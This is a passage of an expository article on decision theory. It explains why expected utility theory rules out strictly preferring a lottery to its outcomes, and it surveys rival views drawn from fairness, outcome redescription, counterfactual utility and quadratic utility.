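# Decision theories that allow a strict preference for lotteries, and their costs in coherence and exploitability

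## Why does expected utility theory never rank a lottery above all its outcomes?

Expected utility theory is the orthodox version of decision theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent facing uncertainty should prefer the option with the greatest expected value, where the agent's own desires determine the value of each possible outcome.

Under expected utility theory, no gamble is better than all of its possible outcomes. If a traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, going to Cardiff is better than tossing a coin between the two. If the traveller likes them equally, the toss is exactly as good as either. Several rival theories let an agent strictly prefer the toss to both. Critics answer that such an agent cannot keep to its own plans, or will end up paying for something it could have kept for free. The dispute is over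 which axioms a rational ranking of gambles must satisfy.

### Lotteries, mixtures and the four axioms

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, and a sure outcome is a lottery that gives one outcome probability 1. Outcomes here are final outcomes, which Gustafsson (2022) defines in *Money-Pump Arguments* as descriptions of the world that capture everything the agent cares about.

Two lotteries A and B can be combined into a mixture, pA + (1 − p)B, which gives A with probability p and B otherwise. Suppose A is an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, and B is Bangkok for sure. The half-and-half mixture of A and B is then a 25% chance of Cardiff, 25% of Amsterdam and 50% of Bangkok. Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes reduction, the principle that only the final probabilities matter to the agent, however many stages of chance produce them. Someone who enjoys the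 suspense of a second draw violates reduction, but this is different from preferring a lottery to every one of its outcomes.

An agent has a strict preference for a lottery, also called a preference for mixing, when it ranks a mixture of options strictly above each of those options.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive numerical utilities from an agent's ranking of lotteries. The modern version of their result uses four axioms.

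Completeness requires that, for any two options A and B, the agent ranks A at least as high as B, B at least as high as A, or both, in which case it is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then it ranks A at least as high as C.

Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. This axiom lets us assign numerical utilities to the outcomes. Suppose the traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. Some people object to continuity because it implies that an agent would accept some tiny risk of death for a gain of $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of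 Philosophy points out that the same people would probably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which also carries a tiny risk of death.

Expected utility theory rules out such a ranking mainly through the independence axiom. Under this axiom, A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p above zero, so whatever two mixtures have in common doesn't affect how they compare. Machina's *Choice Under Uncertainty* gives the usual defence, in which a coin yields C on tails and, on heads, whichever of A or B the agent named before the toss. The agent's choice matters only if the coin lands heads, and then the agent in effect faces a plain choice between A and B, so it ought to choose as it would have without the coin. This argument is persuasive, but it assumes that what might have happened on tails has no bearing on how good A is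 on heads, and a defender of mixing can reject that assumption.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated independence explicitly. In *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, Fishburn and Wakker (1995) trace its first appearance in print to two 1950 papers, one by the economist Jacob Marschak and the other by the mathematician John Nash. Fishburn and Wakker report that the omission caused great confusion until Malinvaud cleared it up in 1952.

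The representation theorem is this. Given a finite set of outcomes, an agent's ranking of all the lotteries over them satisfies the four axioms (with reduction in the background) if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where L yields outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ. The function is unique up to the choice of a zero point and a unit. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, give a computer-checked formalisation.

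### Why a preference for mixing is impossible under the axioms

An expected utility is a weighted average, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. Write u* for the utility of the best outcome L might yield. Then

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ) ≤ p₁u* + … + pₙu* = u*.

The same goes for mixtures of lotteries, because the expected utility of pA + (1 − p)B is p·EU(A) + (1 − p)·EU(B), which lies between EU(A) and EU(B).

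That proof relies on the whole theorem. A more direct one shows that the key axiom is independence. Suppose an agent strictly prefers the mixture M = pA + (1 − p)B to both A and B. By reduction, A is the same lottery as pA + (1 − p)A. This lottery shares the component pA with M, and the remainder is A here but B in M. By independence, the shared component doesn't affect the preference, so the agent must strictly prefer B to A. Similarly, B is the same lottery as pB + (1 − p)B, which shares the component (1 − p)B with M, so the agent must also strictly prefer A to B. These two strict preferences contradict each other.

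This argument uses neither continuity nor completeness. An agent that prefers a mixture of two options to both of them therefore violates independence, unless it violates reduction. It is less obvious which conditions the agent still satisfies, since independence can fail in several ways, most of them unrelated to a preference for lotteries.

### Betweenness and the shape of indifference curves

Independence implies a weaker axiom about mixing, betweenness, under which a mixture of two lotteries never ranks above both or below both. Suppose A is at least as good as B. By independence, mixing each of them with A shows that A is at least as good as the mixture, and mixing each of them with B shows that the mixture is at least as good as B. In *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, Dekel (1986) built a theory of choice on betweenness instead of independence. In Dekel's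 formulation, the mixture ranks strictly between A and B if A is strictly preferred to B, and level with both if they are equally good.

Betweenness can fail in two directions. Preferences are quasi-concave when a mixture of two options is never worse than the worse option, and strictly quasi-concave when it is always better than the worse option. An agent with strictly quasi-concave preferences therefore prefers a mixture of two equally good options to either one. Preferences are quasi-convex when a mixture is never better than the better option, and strictly quasi-convex when it is always worse than the better option. An agent with strictly quasi-convex preferences who likes two lotteries equally would therefore pay to avoid having a coin decide between them.

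We can plot lotteries over a worst, a middle and a best outcome as points on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the chance of the worst outcome and the vertical axis shows the chance of the best; any remaining probability belongs to the middle outcome. The lotteries fill a right-angled triangle, with the middle outcome for sure at the right angle. Moving up or to the left shifts probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so preference rises towards the northwest. Indifference curves join lotteries that the agent ranks equally. Any mixture of two lotteries lies on the straight line between their points, so an agent's attitude to mixing depends on how its indifference curves depart from straight lines.

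Under expected utility theory they do not depart at all. The probabilities enter the formula only as multipliers, and a little algebra gives every indifference curve the same slope,

[u(middle) − u(worst)] / [u(best) − u(middle)].

Under expected utility theory, the indifference curves are straight and parallel, and they are steeper for a more risk-averse agent. Betweenness keeps the curves straight but lets their slopes differ. If preferences are strictly quasi-concave, each curve lies below the straight line joining any two of its points, so every mixture of those two lotteries is on the northwestern, preferred side of the curve. If preferences are strictly quasi-convex, the curve lies above that line and the mixtures are on the worse side. The terms can be confusing because quasi-concave preferences have convex indifference curves, and many economists call the preferences themselves convex.

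Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, use the triangle to show why betweenness rules out a preference for mixing. Suppose an agent strictly prefers q, a mixture of p and r, to both p and r. If the indifference curve through q were straight, it would either run along the line from p to r, making the agent indifferent among all three, or cross that line, leaving p or r on the better side. Both cases contradict the agent's preference, so the curve must bend, which betweenness does not allow.

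### Violating independence is not enough

The most famous violation of independence is a pattern of choices that Maurice Allais described in 1953. *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* (Starmer, 2000) presents it with these sums. The first choice is between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise in both cases. Many people take the sure million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

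Expected utility theory rules out taking the safer option in one choice and the riskier option in the other. Both options in the first choice include an 89% chance of $1 million, and both options in the second include an 89% chance of nothing. The shared part doesn't affect which option has the higher expected utility, so both choices reduce to an 11% chance of $1 million against a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

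People can choose as Allais expected without having a taste or a distaste for mixing. In the triangle, the line joining the first pair of options and the line joining the second pair both have a slope of 10. The Allais pattern requires indifference curves that are steeper than this near the left edge, where the sure million is, and flatter near the bottom right corner. Curves that fan out in this way can all be straight. Starmer describes theories in which they are straight lines radiating from a single point southwest of the triangle.

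A toy rule of this sort makes the point concrete. Score each lottery by

(2 + chance of $5 million) / (0.1 + chance of nothing).

The sure million scores 20, and the gamble offered against it scores about 19.1. In the second choice, the 11% chance of $1 million scores about 2.02 and the 10% chance of $5 million scores 2.1, so an agent that ranks by this rule makes the Allais choices and violates independence. But it is indifferent to mixing lotteries with equal scores. If two lotteries both score s, each one's numerator is s times its denominator, and averaging them preserves that proportion, so every mixture also scores s. Allais choices are therefore weak evidence of a preference for lotteries, and testing for that preference requires looking directly for failures of betweenness.

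### A strong and a mild form of the preference

A preference for mixing that violates betweenness can be strong or mild, depending on what is mixed. An agent with the strong form ranks a mixture of sure outcomes above each of those outcomes. An agent with the mild form ranks a mixture of two options above both of them, where at least one of the options is already risky. The strong form conflicts with a principle that most decision theorists would be very reluctant to abandon.

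The principle is stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least that good, and for some outcome a higher chance. Machina describes the dominating lottery as the result of shifting probability from lower outcomes to higher ones. For example, a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise $30 dominates a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise $20. It is hard to see a reason to prefer the dominated lottery, and Starmer reports a widely held view that any satisfactory theory of how people choose, or of how they should choose, must respect dominance.

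Now suppose an agent ranks a lottery L above every outcome L might yield, and let b be the best of those outcomes by the agent's own ranking. For each outcome of L, getting b for sure gives a probability of 1 of doing at least that well, and L cannot give a higher probability. If any of L's outcomes is worse than b, L gives a probability below 1 of doing as well as b, so b for sure dominates L even though the agent prefers L.

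This leaves a gap when the agent likes all of L's outcomes equally, because none of them is then worse than b. The gap matters because tossing a coin seems most natural when outcomes are tied. Gustafsson holds that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y must prefer it by some margin, so the preference survives when X becomes slightly worse for certain. Taking a cent from the agent in every outcome of L closes the gap. Each outcome is then worse than b, so getting b for certain dominates the reduced lottery. Yet an agent who preferred L by any margin will still choose the reduced lottery if the loss is small enough.

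Someone who wants to defend the strong form can either abandon dominance or argue that the list of outcomes omits something the agent cares about. For example, a parent who tosses a coin to decide which of two children gets the only treat may care about fairness.

The mild form needs no such manoeuvre. Consider an agent that scores lotteries over a worst, a middle and a best outcome by

√(chance of the best) − chance of the worst.

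The score rises with the chance of the best outcome and falls with the chance of the worst, which is all that dominance requires when there are three outcomes. Suppose lottery A gives the best, middle and worst outcomes with probabilities 4%, 86% and 10%, and lottery B gives them with probabilities 36%, 14% and 50%. Both score 0.1. Their half-and-half mixture has probabilities 20%, 50% and 30% and scores about 0.147, so the agent strictly prefers it to both lotteries. The agent still ranks the best outcome for sure, which scores 1, above every lottery.

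Theories that economists use in practice behave the same way. Rank-dependent theories let an agent weight probabilities differently depending on each outcome's rank, and Starmer notes that they respect dominance while allowing indifference curves that bend in favour of mixing. In *Violations of Betweenness and Choice Shifts in Groups*, Blavatskyy and Feri give an example with weights estimated from people's actual choices. A relatively safe lottery gives a 95% chance of a smaller prize and a riskier one gives an 80% chance of a larger prize, with the prizes set so that both lotteries score about 0.607. A mixture of nine parts safe to one part risky scores about 0.625, above both. A mixture made up mostly of the riskier lottery scores below both, so the same agent can like mixing in one region of the triangle and dislike it in another.

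### Things that look like a preference for mixing

Many people who toss coins or gamble satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory. For example, if a risk-seeking agent's utility for money is the square of the dollar amount, an even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 5,000, while $50 for sure has a utility of only 2,500. The agent therefore prefers the gamble to its average payout. But $50 is not a possible outcome of the gamble, and the agent ranks $100 for sure, with a utility of 10,000, above the gamble.

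An agent can toss a coin to choose between two equally good options without strictly preferring the lottery. The coin saves it the trouble of deliberating, and expected utility theory allows this because the toss is exactly as good as either option. Charging for the coin is a fair test of whether the agent strictly prefers the toss, since an agent that is merely indifferent will pick an option outright rather than pay even a cent.

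In game theory, players who maximise expected utility may randomise without preferring to, though it can look as if they do. A mixed strategy is a plan to choose among several actions at random, with set probabilities, and in many games every equilibrium involves one. In such an equilibrium, all the actions a player uses with positive probability must be equally good for that player, since otherwise the player would do better to drop the inferior ones. The mixture is therefore exactly as good as each action in it. The particular probabilities matter because changing them would give the opponent a reason to play differently.

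Randomising to stay unpredictable is harder to classify, because an agent that satisfies all the axioms can strictly prefer to toss a coin. Suppose two players each show a coin. The first wins if the sides differ, but the second is good enough at reading people to match any side the first settles on. The first player is then certain to lose by choosing either heads or tails, but wins half the time by letting a fair toss decide, out of the opponent's sight. A mixture of two certain losses would still be a certain loss. The toss does better because it changes what the opponent can do, and therefore the probabilities of the outcomes, so the agent has not ranked a mixture above the options mixed.

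## Why would anyone want a lottery more than its outcomes?

The usual reason is fairness, and the best-known case for it comes from a dispute about utilitarianism. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived a form of utilitarianism from assumptions about how people rank lotteries. Segal's *Randomization and Fairness* sets out these assumptions. Every individual ranks lotteries over social policies by expected utility, and so does society as a whole. Society also respects unanimity, meaning that it prefers lottery p to lottery q if at least one person does and nobody prefers q to p. Harsanyi proved that such a society must rank policies by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

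### Diamond's coin toss

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to the assumption that society ranks lotteries by expected utility. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients with equal claims to it. Each patient's utility is 1 with the kidney and 0 without it, and society weights the two patients equally.

| | Give it to patient 1 | Give it to patient 2 | Toss a fair coin |
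|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1's expected utility | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Patient 2's expected utility | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The totals are equal, so Harsanyi's society has no reason to toss the coin. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives a "fair shake" to the patient who goes without.

Building a dislike of inequality into society's ranking does not make the toss better than a plain decision for one patient. Suppose society takes 0.6 off the total whenever one patient gets everything, so that either allocation scores 0.4. The toss always ends in one of those two allocations, so its expected score is also 0.4. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, show more generally that the toss cannot rank higher under any theory that first values each final allocation without regard to its probability and then combines the values. They trace the conflict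 to a principle they call state dominance, under which one option is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good however the uncertainty resolves. If the coin favours patient 1, the toss and a plain decision for patient 1 have the same result. If it favours patient 2, the results differ but are equally good. State dominance therefore implies that the toss is no better than the decision. Anyone who agrees with Diamond that the toss is better has to reject the principle or describe the outcomes differently.

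Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, find that even very weak requirements of fairness in people's prospects before the lottery is drawn are inconsistent with independence.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives a household version of the example. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children whom she loves equally. She doesn't mind which child gets it, yet she strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. Machina asks what she should do once the coin has landed, but the preference itself is what matters here. The mother is a single agent ranking her own options, so the trouble can't be blamed on the idea that society has preferences at all, as it could in Diamond's example. Her ranking also has the strong form, since she puts a lottery above each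 of its final outcomes.

Segal collects other reasons for drawing lots. One is fairness, as when Clytemnestra tells Agamemnon in Euripides' *Iphigenia in Aulis* that the Greeks should have drawn lots over whose daughter must die. A lottery is also simpler than defending an answer to hard questions, such as whether a kidney should go to someone aged 60, someone aged 25 or a five-day-old baby, or whether parents should come before people without children. The person in charge may also find it morally easier to toss a coin. These last reasons are weaker than they look, since an agent that satisfies every axiom can also give something up to avoid a painful decision. Only fairness seems to make the toss a better way of deciding who gets the good.

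Theorists also differ on who holds the preference for the lottery. Segal describes a model, developed with Larry Epstein, in which individuals care only about their own welfare and are indifferent to randomising, so only society's ranking (a quadratic function of people's utilities) favours the toss. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra instead attribute the preference to each person, who has a self-interested ranking and a fairness ranking as well as the ranking that shows up in choices. A third possibility is that the patients themselves value a half chance of a kidney at more than half the value of a kidney. If a kidney were worth 1 to each of two patients and a half chance were worth 0.6, the toss would total 1.2, and a planner who added up these values would choose it. Rank-dependent theories are the leading family that allows such valuations, but Bradley and Stefánsson find that they deliver Diamond's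 judgement only with rather ad hoc assumptions linking the planner's attitudes to the patients'.

### Compromise and caution

Fairness between people is closely related to compromise between them. Suppose society ranks two policies equally but somebody prefers the first. Then somebody else must prefer the second, or society would have preferred the first by unanimity. Segal calls a coin toss between the two a "natural compromise". A coin toss can also be a compromise for a married couple who want to live in different cities, or for one person whose values conflict.

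A related reason is caution about one's own tastes. Suppose the traveller from the earlier examples cannot tell whether Cardiff or Bangkok would be more enjoyable. One utility function assigns 1 to Cardiff and 0 to Bangkok, and the other does the reverse. A cautious traveller might score each plan by the lower of its two expected utilities. Each city then scores 0, and a fair toss between them scores ½.

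The preference comes from the traveller's caution, not from the uncertainty. If the traveller thought the two utility functions equally likely and averaged them, both cities and the toss would score ½, in line with expected utility theory.

Caution can also produce the mild form of the preference when both utility functions agree that more money is better. If one function assigns 0, 1 and 9 to $0, $50 and $100, and the other assigns 0, 5 and 6, then getting $50 for sure has expected utilities of 1 and 5, so it scores 1, the lower of the two. A one-in-six chance of $100 has expected utilities of 1.5 and 1, so it also scores 1. A half-and-half mixture of these two options has expected utilities of 1.25 and 3, so it scores 1.25. The agent prefers this mixture to either option but would still rather have $100 for sure than any lottery over these amounts.

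A weakness of this example is that it depends on how the two utility functions are scaled. The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so expected utility theory allows us to multiply the second function by ten. The first function then always gives the lower number, and the preference for the mixture disappears. Someone who appeals to caution, or to compromise between utility functions, needs to explain how to put them on a common scale.

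### Harsanyi's replies, and the value of a chance

Segal reports that Harsanyi had two answers. First, he argued that lotteries do not produce equal allocations. Once the coin has landed, one patient has the kidney and the other has nothing, just as if someone had decided it. Second, he argued that people who find it morally easier to use a coin are fooling themselves, because nobody has to obey the coin, and whoever acts on it has decided to.

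The first answer also applies to the cautious traveller, who will end up in a single city that one of the two utility functions rates at zero. But it doesn't settle the matter, because Diamond agreed that the final allocations are equally unequal and still thought the toss was better. Harsanyi also needs the premise that only final allocations count.

The philosopher John Broome developed the best-known theory on which something else counts. Piller (2016), in *Treating Broome Fairly*, explains that for Broome fairness depends on how one person's treatment compares with another's, and requires equal treatment of equal claims. A hospital that threw the kidney away would treat the two patients perfectly fairly, but it would also do something terrible, so one must weigh fairness against the good that the kidney does. A lottery provides some of both, because somebody receives the kidney and the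 patients have an equal chance of receiving it. Broome calls this chance a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim. He recommends a lottery when fairness matters and the claims are equal or roughly equal.

Henning (2015), in *From Choice to Chance?*, doubts that anyone has a duty to hold such lotteries, and in particular that a chance is a good in its own right. Suppose several hungry people have one can of food between them. One procedure gives everybody a can opener and then allocates the can, while another gives one person both. Under the first procedure, an opener is worth having, since one might win the can. It would still be a mean joke to tell the losers that they at least got an opener. Similarly, a chance may be worth having only given that there is going to be a lottery.

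Henning then asks the reader to imagine needing rescue. The rescuer might toss a coin between you and another person, or might save whoever's name was written earlier on a slip of paper. You think the name is equally likely to be yours or the other person's. Henning thinks you would not pay for the coin toss, since your prospects of survival are the same either way. Adding value for the chance itself would count those prospects twice. Now suppose you think the name is very slightly more likely to be yours. If a fair chance had value of its own, that value could outweigh the small difference, and you would have reason to hope for the coin toss even though it made your survival less likely, which Henning calls a nonsense possibility.

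In Henning's last case, you have already lost the toss, and the authorities are thinking of declaring it invalid and holding another, in which your chance of winning will be lower. If they do, it will turn out that you never really had a 50% chance, but you would surely not complain about losing that chance.

These cases are persuasive about what a chance is worth to the person who has it, but they count for less against Broome if Piller reads him correctly. According to Piller, a lottery partly satisfies the demands of fairness but does not even partly satisfy anyone's claim to the good, and most of Broome's commentators, including Henning, have missed this difference. Diamond's table fits this reading. Each patient's expected utility from the toss is ½, with nothing added for having had a chance. If the toss is better, the improvement must lie in the relation between the two patients.

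Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, takes a position in between. Lazenby thinks that chances count, and points to series of lotteries, where one person having already had a chance seems to be a reason to give the next one to somebody else. But Lazenby ranks the fairness of a lottery strictly below fairness in the final allocation. This makes the preference for a lottery less robust than it is on Broome's view, under which a hospital might toss a coin even though one patient's claim is slightly stronger. For Lazenby, any difference in the fairness of the final allocations overrides the toss, so the lottery can only settle ties.

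Henning also denies only that people must use lotteries, and allows that they may if they like. The mother can rationally prefer the toss without having a duty to use it, provided it is not irrational to care about how a child came to get the treat.

### Describing the outcomes more finely

The main attempt to reconcile the mother's preference with expected utility theory starts from this last point. It holds that if she cares how a child gets the treat, "Abigail gets the treat" does not fully describe an outcome. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother said so" are different outcomes, and the mother may assign them different utilities. Broome defended this approach in *Weighing Goods* (1991).

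Suppose that either child getting the treat by decree has utility 1, and either child getting it after a fair toss has utility 1.2. The expected utility of the toss is then

½ × 1.2 + ½ × 1.2 = 1.2,

which is more than 1, so she tosses. She doesn't violate independence, because the proof that a preference for mixing violates it needs the preferred lottery to be a mixture of the two rejected options. The toss is no longer a mixture of the two decrees. It is a mixture of two other outcomes, which she ranks exactly level with it.

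The redescription also makes her choice consistent with stochastic dominance. Suppose she has to pay a little for the coin, which lowers the utility of both outcomes of the toss to 1.19, and she still tosses it. Before the redescription, this meant choosing a dominated lottery, but now each outcome of the toss is better than either decree.

Redescription is a defence of the mother's behaviour on the grounds that she doesn't prefer a lottery to its outcomes, and so isn't an example of the preference in dispute.

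Bradley and Stefánsson grant that there is some truth in this reply, but they point out that it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether one can do so without contradiction. One difficulty is that the new outcomes refer to the lottery that produced them. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes that the agent can rank every lottery over the outcomes, including those that give a single outcome for sure. The mother must therefore be able to rank a lottery that is certain to give the outcome "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss". But a toss that is certain to favour Abigail isn't fair. The mother may be able to form some attitude to this impossible option, but no choice could reveal it.

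Biased coins raise a worse difficulty. If it matters that the toss was fair, it presumably also matters whether the odds were 60–40 or 99–1, so each bias needs its own pair of outcomes. Let V(p) be the score that the agent gives to a toss in which Abigail wins with probability p. V can be any function whatever. Now assign the utility V(p) to both outcomes of that toss. Its expected utility is

p × V(p) + (1 − p) × V(p) = V(p).

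So every possible ranking of tosses maximises expected utility under some description of the outcomes, including the ranking of an agent who, for no reason, most prefers a 37% chance for Abigail. If we can redescribe outcomes without restriction, the mother satisfies the axioms, but she would satisfy them whatever her preferences were.

### When may two outcomes count as different?

The same trick works against axioms that hardly anyone wants to give up. A traveller who prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, Amsterdam to Bangkok and Bangkok to Cardiff seems to plainly violate transitivity. But we can distinguish "Cardiff when the alternative was Amsterdam" from "Cardiff when the alternative was Bangkok", and do the same for the other cities. That gives six outcomes, which the traveller has compared only in three separate pairs, so the preferences no longer form a cycle.

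Broome argued against what he called moderate Humeanism, the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. If agents may distinguish outcomes however they please, coherence rules nothing out, so the view permits any preferences at all. To prevent this, Broome counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. If nobody could rationally care about the difference between them, the agent must be indifferent, and so must treat them as the same.

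The restriction gives the right kind of answer in the clear cases. The traveller has to explain why having turned down Amsterdam makes Cardiff better or worse, and the admirer of 37% chances what is special about 37%. The mother can point to fairness, and Broome's theory of fairness offers an account of why it is reasonable to care about that.

It is much less clear how to explain the mild form of the preference, in which an agent prefers a mixture of two money gambles to either gamble alone. Fairness between children doesn't apply here. Redescribing the outcomes would mean distinguishing $50 won in one gamble from $50 won in the other, and giving a reason to care about the difference. Regret or disappointment might be such a reason for some gambles. But an agent that simply ranks mixtures higher has no such reason, so under Broome's restriction it still violates independence.

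*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* argues, in reply to Broome and on behalf of the moderate Humean, that decision theory doesn't need such a restriction. On this view, the standard theory already assumes that the description of a decision problem includes everything relevant to the agent. What the agent cares about therefore determines the outcomes, and the theorist can't redescribe them just to save an axiom. But outcomes can still include 37% chances if the agent sincerely cares about them.

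Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine how well the strategy handles other counterexamples, including the Allais choices. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would rather keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility and put the constraints on the utility function. He reports Mongin and Baccelli's complaint that modelling regret this way would be "utterly unpractical", and suggests that they may be right for some purposes, where it is more convenient to define utility over material goods alone and change the rule.

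If we accept Broome's remedy, we can't condemn the mother on formal grounds alone. Whether she violates independence now depends on whether it is rational to care about a fair procedure, which the axioms don't settle. Someone who thinks this concern is irrational can still accuse her of violating independence, but only on the basis of that prior judgement about fairness.

### Utilities that depend on what might have happened

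Several authors have tried to give the added outcomes some structure by saying more exactly what the mother cares about. In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) propose that the value of what happens can depend on what would have happened otherwise. They use Diamond's example, with patients called Ann and Bob.

| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss | Ann | Bob |
| Ann regardless | Ann | Ann |
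| Bob regardless | Bob | Bob |

Independence requires us to ignore heads when comparing the toss with "Ann regardless", because Ann gets the kidney on heads under both plans. The economist Paul Samuelson gave a version of the usual defence in 1952: since the coin cannot land both ways, the outcome on one side should not affect the choice on the other. Bradley and Stefánsson find two ideas in this defence. The first, which they call ethical actualism, is that only what actually happens matters. The second, independence proper, is that the value of what happens on heads doesn't depend on what would have happened on tails.

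Neither idea implies the other. Suppose someone thinks an outcome is slightly better, whoever gets the kidney, if Bob would have got it had the coin landed the other way. This person cares about something that never happened and so rejects ethical actualism. But independence may still hold, because this small bonus is added to the value of whatever else happens. Diamond's preference is different because the value of Bob's lost chance depends on his not getting the kidney.

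In the formal model, an outcome records both who gets the kidney and who would have got it if the coin had landed the other way. Suppose Ann getting it is worth 1.2 if Bob would have got it otherwise, and 1 if Ann would have got it anyway, and the same holds with the names swapped. Then tossing the coin is worth 1.2, and giving the kidney to the same person however the coin lands is worth 1.

Bradley and Stefánsson fit these values into Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which agents rank propositions instead of lotteries. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it might be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition holds. The theory doesn't assume independence, but it does assume that a proposition is never better than the best way for it to be true. Diamond's preference respects this, because every way the toss can turn out is worth 1.2. No lottery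 is better than all of its outcomes once those outcomes include what might have been. Bradley and Stefánsson prove that maximising expected utility in the usual sense requires both independence and ethical actualism, and conclude that rationality does not require maximising expected utility in that sense. *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism* (Stefánsson 2015) applies the same theory to intuitions about the fair distribution of chances.

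This redescription is more disciplined than labelling an outcome "fair toss", because the model specifies which facts about the coin matter. But with only the utilities given above, it awkwardly gives a biased toss the same score as a fair one, 1.2. Even if the coin lands heads 99 times in 100, it is still true when Ann wins that Bob would have won on tails, so his one-in-a-hundred chance counts as much as an even one. Ranking the fair coin higher requires outcomes that also specify the odds.

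Bradley and Stefánsson's 2023 paper uses a theory called chance-sensitive utility, in which agents can care directly about how chances are distributed, as they care about money or health. A planner who values equality can therefore value equal chances, which explains why the planner prefers the fair coin to the biased one. But state dominance no longer holds over ordinary allocations, and the problem with the function V(p) returns, because a utility that can depend on the chances in any way can fit any ranking. The explanation has content only to the extent that something else, such as an aversion to inequality, restricts how utility varies with the odds.

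In the most recent treatment, *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) consider another kind of counterfactual. They let utility depend on what would have happened under a different decision, as well as on what did happen. For example, a doctor choosing between an experimental drug and a standard treatment may think it worse to kill a patient with the new drug than to let one die whom the drug would have saved.

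This can lead to the choice of an option that does worse on average. Koch and colleagues imagine a judge who can release arrestees or impose cash bail. With bail, 6/7 of the arrestees avoid a new arrest, compared with 5/6 if released. If how an arrestee would behave under bail is independent of how they would behave if released, bail prevents a new arrest in 1/7 of cases (about 14%) and causes a new arrest in 5/42 of cases (about 12%). A judge who gives half as much weight to preventing an arrest as to causing one will release them, since half of 14% is less than 12%. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil had earlier used the same numbers in a story about Russian roulette, where they recommend the gun that is more likely to kill you. They had concluded that such utilities violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

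According to Koch and colleagues, whether preferring a lottery to its outcomes violates the axioms depends on what the agent is ranking. A ranking by expected counterfactual utility satisfies all four axioms if each outcome includes the decision taken and what would happen under every available decision. The violations appear only when outcomes are described by their realised results alone. Adding an axiom that makes the results of decisions not taken irrelevant turns the theory back into the standard one.

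The agent is coherent, but data generally do not determine the expected utility of its decisions, because nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared on both treatments. The data determine it in every population only if the utility function is a sum of separate terms, one for each decision's result, which excludes the judge's kind of concern about who in particular suffers a harm. The agent must also be able to rank imaginary policies that treat each patient according to what would have happened under both treatments. Finally, the preferences inferred from its pairwise choices between realised lotteries can be cyclic.

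The theory does not by itself allow the mother to strictly prefer the coin toss, though. Its counterfactuals concern what would have followed from other decisions, and the expected utility of a policy that picks between two decisions at random is the weighted average of theirs. Tossing the coin can therefore never have a higher expected utility than giving the treat to whichever child is the better choice. She could avoid this by listing the toss as a third decision and assigning a higher utility to a treat that comes from it, but that is Broome's redescription again and needs the same defence.

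## Which theories of risk permit a preference for mixing?

Other theories change the rule of maximising expected utility instead of redescribing the outcomes. Most of them follow what Starmer calls the conventional strategy, in which the agent has a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of lotteries that respects stochastic dominance but satisfies an axiom weaker than independence. Dominance rules out the strong form of the preference, so these theories can permit only the mild form, in which at least one of the options mixed is already risky. One theory of social choice is an exception.

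### Quadratic utility

Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, since each one enters the formula once, multiplied by a fixed utility. Chew, Epstein and Segal (1991), in *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility*, studied formulas in which the probabilities enter in pairs:

V(p) = Σᵢ Σⱼ φ(xᵢ, xⱼ) pᵢ pⱼ.

Here φ gives a number to every pair of outcomes, and the order within the pair doesn't matter. V can be read as the average score φ gives to the results of two draws from the lottery. If φ(x, y) is the average of u(x) and u(y), V is ordinary expected utility.

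The simplest case that favours mixing is the product of two expected utilities,

V(p) = E_p[u] × E_p[v],

where E_p[u] is the expected value of u under lottery p. Suppose the two functions are as follows.

| | $0 | $40 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| v | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

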